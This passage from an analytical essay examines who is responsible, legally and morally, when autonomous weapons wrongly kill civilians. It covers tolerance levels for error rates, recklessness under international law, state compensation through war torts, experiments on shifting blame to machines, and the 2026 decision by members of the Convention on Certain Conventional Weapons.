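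Simpson and Müller agree that such a gap can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller deny that the same is true of child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and forced them to fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed, because they armed the children and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely.

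The Kony example might seem not to apply to a careful army, because Kony wanted unjust killings and a careful army does not. Simpson and Müller respond with a milder example, in which an adult hands a learner the car keys and lets him drive off alone. The adult is responsible for the crash, even though driving is acceptable, because it is negligent to give a task to someone who is not quite competent to do it.

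This reply to Sparrow is convincing, but it depends on the adults being at fault. If a well-tested weapon is good enough to use, the commander who uses it is not negligent. The comparison with the learner then gives no reason to blame him, though it still gives a reason to hold him answerable.

Other philosophers, Champagne and Tonkens, propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* to fill the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for the machine beforehand. The family would then know whom to ask. But volunteering for blame does not make a general guilty, any more than offering to go to prison for her son's theft makes a mother a thief. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead assigns responsibility through the chain of command, which already divides it among many people.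 This matches how armies work, but when many people each have a small share, each can blame someone else.

### Regulator, engineer and commander

Simpson and Müller deal with this last problem by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. They take their model from civil engineering. If a driver takes a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge with a published limit of five tonnes and the bridge collapses, he is responsible. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably so is the official who inspected their work. The same scheme applied to autonomous weapons looks like this:

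| Who | Duty | To blame for wrongful deaths when |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Set the tolerance level, test weapons against it and license them | They fail to regulate |
| Engineers | Design and build the weapon to that level | The weapon falls short of the level and kills someone as a result |
| Commanders | Use the weapon only in the conditions for which it has a licence | They use it elsewhere and someone dies |

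Ignorance can move responsibility from one party to another. An engineer who meets the legal standard, and has no reason to know that morality requires a stricter one, is not at fault. Simpson and Müller think responsibility is then public.

The scheme is clearer than anything in Sparrow's article, but it depends on people agreeing on the duties in advance. In the Minab case, the maker of the targeting software and the staff who used it apparently had different ideas of who should check for outdated intelligence.

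### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Suppose that everyone does what the table requires, and that the authorities set the level that morality requires, which permits a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. The engineers meet that level, and the commander stays within the licence. Some civilians will still die. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for these deaths, and they call this the *permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap*. They accept it because we cannot blame people for failing to do what they were not required to do, and the tolerance level is by definition the reliability they were required to achieve.

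This gap is narrower than Sparrow's because somebody may still be responsible. In Simpson and Müller's malaria drug example, the company sells the drug knowing that it can cause hallucinations, so the company is responsible for them and may owe the patients compensation. But if the drug is valuable enough to justify the risk, the company has done nothing wrong by selling it. In the same way, a permitted mistake infringes each civilian's right to life but does not violate it.

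Because the permitted rate applies to a total, it is hard to say anything about a particular death. If a weapon attacks 1,000 combatants, a rate of one in 100 permits about ten civilian deaths. If 14 civilians die, the engineers have not necessarily failed, because a weapon that met the rate exactly would kill 14 or more about one time in seven, assuming that its errors are independent. If 20 die, the excess is very unlikely to be bad luck, but nobody can say which ten deaths the rate allowed. Each family knows only that the weapon was probably about twice as dangerous as it should have been, and that their relative would have had a roughly even chance of surviving if the engineers had done their work properly. This would make it very difficult for a court to convict someone of causing a particular death, but a fund could pay all 20 families without deciding which deaths were excess.

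### Whether a foreseen death is an accident

Simpson and Müller compare the blameless collapse of a bridge in a once-in-300-years flood to death by lightning or a hungry crocodile. But an official who permits one civilian death for every 100 combatants comes close to deciding how many civilians may die, and nobody decides that for lightning. When the tenth civilian dies, she cannot call it an accident that no one could have expected, because she expected it and had written down and signed the permitted figure.

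Sparrow's footnote on weapons of mass destruction contains an argument for this objection. He observes that people readily hold whoever orders an attack with these weapons responsible for every civilian it kills, partly because that person can be expected to know that civilians will die. The people who approve an autonomous weapon have the same sort of knowledge when its error rate has been measured.

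The objection defeats the comparison with lightning, but it shows only that the official is responsible for the deaths, which Simpson and Müller can accept, as they do for the drug company. To show that she is also to blame, one would have to show that the permitted rate was too high. A surgeon who knows that one patient in 200 will die of a certain operation does not call those deaths accidents either, and we do not usually blame her for them. It would be better to describe the weapon's permitted errors as killings that the force foresaw and considered justified than to call them accidents. The family would then have someone to question and a claim to dispute, which is most of what Sparrow thought they were owed.

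The official is innocent only if the permitted rate is also morally justified. A government that legally permits one civilian death for every two combatants killed does not make those deaths blameless by putting the rate in a regulation. If morality requires a lower rate, the people who chose the higher one are to blame for the additional deaths.

### Honest mistake and recklessness in law

*War torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that under international law and most national law, a war crime must be wilful. Depending on the crime, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused intended the violation or was reckless about it. A machine has no state of mind, so the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) suggests that the person who chose to use it may be a better candidate for guilt.

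An honest mistake is therefore usually a defence. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for, among other things, laying waste to the far north of Norway as he retreated. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal judged him by the situation as it honestly appeared to him at the time and acquitted him on that charge. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for a Taliban-held building, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

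Recklessness is harder because international courts treat it differently. Under the Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I, a person also acts wilfully if they are not certain of a result but accept that it may happen. Ordinary negligence is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a stricter general rule, under which a person must mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this rule to exclude recklessness.

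Someone who launches a weapon knowing that it wrongly kills in one attack out of 1,000 accepts the possibility of a wrongful death. Read literally, the commentary's definition would make him reckless, along with every general who sends out infantry knowing that soldiers make mistakes. English and American criminal lawyers avoid such results by requiring that the risk also be unjustified, and some such condition seems necessary here. Suppose tests of a weapon show one wrongful killing per 1,000 attacks in open country and one per ten in towns. Two commanders read the test report, and the first uses the weapon in open country while the second uses it in a town. Only the second looks reckless, and since both knew the rates, the reason is the size of the risk he took.

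Knowing a machine's error rate is not reckless in itself, but a person who knows it cannot claim ignorance. A court must then decide whether the rate was too high, with no set figure to compare it with.

The International Criminal Court's test, like double effect, also leaves it unclear whether to judge each attack or the whole campaign. The first commander knows that a single attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a wrongful death, so he hardly knows that it will cause one. Over 5,000 attacks, he is practically certain that at least one wrongful death will follow. But the crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack against them, and he aimed none of the 5,000 at anyone he believed to be a civilian, so a court would probably acquit him.

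Prosecutors might do better with the rule against indiscriminate attacks. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* notes that it is hard to see how anyone could direct a significantly unreliable weapon at a specific military objective, as that rule requires. The fault would then lie in the choice of weapon, and the prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to hit the victim. But whether a weapon is "significantly" unreliable is again a matter of degree.

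If guilt depends on what a commander knew, armies also have an incentive not to test their weapons. The case against the second commander rests on his having read the report. If nobody had tested the weapon in a town, he could have said he did not know it would perform so badly, and he might have been guilty only of negligence, which is not a war crime on the commentary's reading. A duty to test, like the one Simpson and Müller give to public authorities, would make that ignorance itself a fault.

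### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof concludes that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of the law of war without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should be criminally liable in such cases. One reason to believe the prediction is the theory of *normal accidents*, according to which complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually fail.

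Her remedy comes from civil law, in which someone who causes harm may have to pay for it without being a criminal. Courts developed the modern law of torts, or civil wrongs, when factories began to injure workers and bystanders in large numbers. Her 2016 article *War Torts* uses the term for serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. The state would pay without the victim having to find a guilty officer.

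That version would have done nothing for the victims of lawful attacks. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) explains that states must currently compensate civilians for harm from unlawful acts, though they often fail to pay, but owe them nothing for harm from lawful ones. A civilian killed by one of a well-tested weapon's permitted mistakes might well be owed nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same short title, therefore extends the proposal to lawful acts, so that a state would pay for the civilian harm it caused in war whether or not anybody had done wrong.

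Simpson and Müller think that somebody may owe compensation for a death even when nobody is to blame for it. The extended proposal closely fits such cases, since Crootof describes an institution that would collect the compensation. Simpson and Müller also suggest in a note that the law might require perfect reliability even though morality does not, because the threat of liability could do much to reduce unjust deaths.

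How much compensation would encourage an army to prevent wrongful deaths depends on the size of the payments. Suppose a force expects five wrongful deaths a year, and engineers could halve that number for two million dollars a year. If the state pays 5,000 dollars for each death, the improvement saves it only 12,500 dollars a year. Payments that small may console a family, but they give the army almost no financial reason to kill fewer people. The improvement would pay for itself only if each death cost the state more than 800,000 dollars.

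A state that pays for every death it admits also has a reason to admit fewer. Khan and Gopal's visits to bombed sites in Iraq suggested a rate of deadly strikes 31 times as high as the one the coalition reported. Whoever counted the deaths would largely determine how much the state paid, so the proposal needs an independent body to investigate claims. Crootof (2023) notes in *Implementing War Torts* that states now tend to set up a new institution for each crisis, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, and that this practice helps only civilians who have political support.

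Governments have their own objections. Ronen's *Avoid or compensate?* examines a similar rule of nearly strict liability and predicts that it would disrupt the existing balance of powers and interests in the law of armed conflict. A poor country defending itself in its own cities might owe more than it could pay, while a rich invader could treat the payments as a running cost.

Philosophers also worry that a rich army could buy permission to kill. Eggert, who defends redress, compares buying permission to the medieval sale of indulgences, in which people paid the Church to reduce the penalty for their sins. She answers that compensation can be valuable without making the killing any more permissible. She also points out that people can owe compensation without being morally responsible, because they caused the harm, benefited from it, or belong to the group that did. So even if Sparrow were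 right that nobody is morally responsible for what a very autonomous machine does, its victims could still have a claim against the state that owned it.

Eggert nevertheless sees a loss when nobody is responsible. Other things being equal, a world in which the people who did wrong make amends is better than one in which a treasury pays because it can. But if soldiers would wrongfully kill 40 people and somebody could answer for those deaths, while machines would wrongfully kill 20 and nobody could, it would be perverse to choose the soldiers so that 40 families had someone to blame. Eggert calls such a preference fetishistic. Responsibility for killings matters because the victims' rights matter, and not killing them would protect those rights better. She leaves open how much redress should count when the difference in deaths is small.

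### Escaping punishment by using a machine

A commander who expects less blame for a machine's mistake than for a soldier's has a reason to send the machine even when it is no safer. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people are punished less for a machine's mistake, though they used puzzles and small sums of money instead of weapons.

Researchers recruited 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved up to ten picture puzzles in five minutes, then chose whether his own answers or an agent's would count. For 76 participants the agent was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The choice did not directly affect the participant's own pay. The researchers picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money only if it was right. That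 third person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to four euros, and stated in advance what he would do in each case.

After a success, it made no significant difference who or what had solved the puzzle. After a failure, the average adjustments, in ten-cent units, were as follows:

| Available agent | Decision-maker's own answer was wrong | Agent's answer was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
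| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 (p = 0.559) |
| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 (p = 0.041) |

People who had relied on an algorithm that failed ended up about 44 cents better off than people who had failed by themselves. Relying on a person who failed brought no clear advantage. "Punishment" is slightly misleading here, since the adjustment was on average a reward in every case.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues tested each row separately and found one difference significant and the other not, which does not show that the two differences differ from each other. A rough calculation from their published figures puts the gap between the rows at 3.5 units, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The participants also did not exploit the supposed advantage. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to the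 person, which is not a significant difference. Delegation was mainly predicted by how badly people thought they had done on the puzzles.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), a later experiment, suggests otherwise. Participants considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but punished them about equally. Both results could be right, because following advice is not the same as handing over a decision. Researchers have also described the opposite danger, in which the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a failure he could not have prevented. Neither experiment involved a death, and a court martial does not decide punishment the way a student does in a laboratory with four euros to give or take away. At most, the experiments are a reason to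 assign responsibility before anyone knows who would benefit from blaming the machine.

### Rules without a number

Simpson and Müller want governments to set the tolerance level and to license weapons only after thorough testing. No government is known to have published such a level. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but the directive does not specify how rare these failures must be. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use.

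The duty to minimise failures resembles Simpson and Müller's second condition, that the risk to civilians be as low as is feasible. The directive has no counterpart to their first condition, that this risk be lower than the risk from human forces. It states no figure that would rule out a weapon that is as safe as engineers can make it but still more dangerous to civilians than infantry.

The International Committee of the Red Cross does not give a permitted error rate either. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. That would not necessarily exclude a weapon with a high error rate. If a weapon consistently kills wrongly in one attack out of ten, people can predict how many attacks will go wrong, though not which ones. The organisation also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.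 This would rule out a classifier that picks out human beings, whatever its error rate, but leave deaths from weapons aimed at vehicles or buildings to other rules. The UN expert group's 2026 definition of lethal autonomous weapons likewise does not depend on how often a weapon errs.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving a number out of a treaty. The share of civilians among a weapon's victims depends on where a force uses it, so a single figure would be too strict for the open sea and too lax for a city. An army might also treat a legal maximum as an allowance and stop improving its weapons once they met it. But somebody has to choose a number anyway, because a classifier cannot run without a threshold. If no public rule exists, the choice falls to an engineer, a contractor or a staff officer, as reportedly happened with Lavender. A treaty could avoid naming a figure but still require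 each state to record one for each weapon and type of terrain, so that investigators could later see what rate the state had accepted and who had signed off on it.

### The decision of November 2026

States will now have a chance to write such a requirement. They have already restricted incendiary weapons and banned blinding lasers under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, after a review conference in Geneva, they agreed that a group of governmental experts should develop an international instrument within two years, the Turkish outlet Anews reports.

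They did not agree on what kind of instrument it should be, and the group will make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one straight away, as 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before.

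Who answers for the deaths depends partly on whether the instrument is a political declaration or a protocol. If it is a declaration, a state that exceeds its own recorded error rate will face criticism. If it is a protocol, exceeding a limit could be unlawful, and the state would then owe compensation under existing rules, without needing Crootof's extension to lawful harm.

### A proposal for risk thresholds

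*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, gives the most detailed suggestion for how such an instrument might sort weapons. It uses a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that divides a risk into the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what others can do in response. For an autonomous weapon, the hazard includes its explosive charge and how long it operates unsupervised. Exposure includes the civilians nearby, who are more vulnerable if they cannot move away. Responses include using a remote switch to stop the attack.

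An assessor would use all this to estimate how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and would look up the combination in a grid. Blanchard and colleagues offer this one as an illustration:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
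| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The bands are much too wide for wrongful killing. Even if a civilian's death counts as major harm, a weapon that wrongly killed in one attack out of six would be rated a "low" risk, the same as one that did so in one attack out of a million. A weapon's rating also depends on the period assessed. At one wrongful death per 1,000 attacks, a single attack is a low risk, but a campaign of 5,000 attacks is an extreme risk because it is almost certain to kill someone wrongfully. Blanchard and colleagues know that such grids have serious critics, and discuss replacing the bands with continuous scales. That would solve the first problem, but regulators would still have to say whether they were rating an attack or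 a campaign.

The proposal's more useful advice is to treat an estimate that rests on weak evidence as a higher risk than the same estimate with strong evidence behind it. Suppose one weapon has made no errors in 15 trials and another has made none in 3,000. The first could still have a true error rate of almost one in five, so a regulator who followed this advice would rate it as riskier.

The grid only measures the risk. To decide how much of it to tolerate, Blanchard and colleagues turn to a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Let *I* be how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as the duty to spare civilians, *C* how important its military purpose is in the circumstances, and *A* and *B* the general weights of the principle and the purpose. The result is

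(*I* × *A*) / (*C* × *B*),

and the higher it is, the stronger the case for protecting the principle. Suppose that *A* and *B* are equal and that assessors score the rest on a scale of 2, 4 and 16. A weapon with a moderate interference of 4 gets a result of 2 if its purpose is minor and 0.25 if its purpose is vital. As with the balancing rule for a single shot, a large enough military benefit can outweigh almost any danger to civilians.

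Blanchard and colleagues decline to put real numbers into the formula, because states have not agreed on any and the choice could seem arbitrary. They would have a forum of armed forces, civilian populations, humanitarian organisations and others establish the international community's "risk appetite". The phrase comes from business, where a company decides how much risk to accept in pursuit of its own goals. It fits war badly because the state that wants the weapon and the people it may kill by mistake have different goals. Averaging their appetites for risk would not make the result acceptable to the people at risk.

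A national agency that licensed autonomous weapons would answer to the soldiers they protect and the taxpayers who buy them, but the civilians in danger would mostly live abroad. Medicine regulators, by contrast, answer to the public that will take the drugs. An international forum could give those civilians some representation, although, as Blanchard and colleagues admit, it is hard to say who belongs to a global community. Many of the 163 states that called for negotiations are more likely to face these weapons than to build them, so their governments have a reason to press for a low permitted rate. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any member that builds the weapons can block an agreement.
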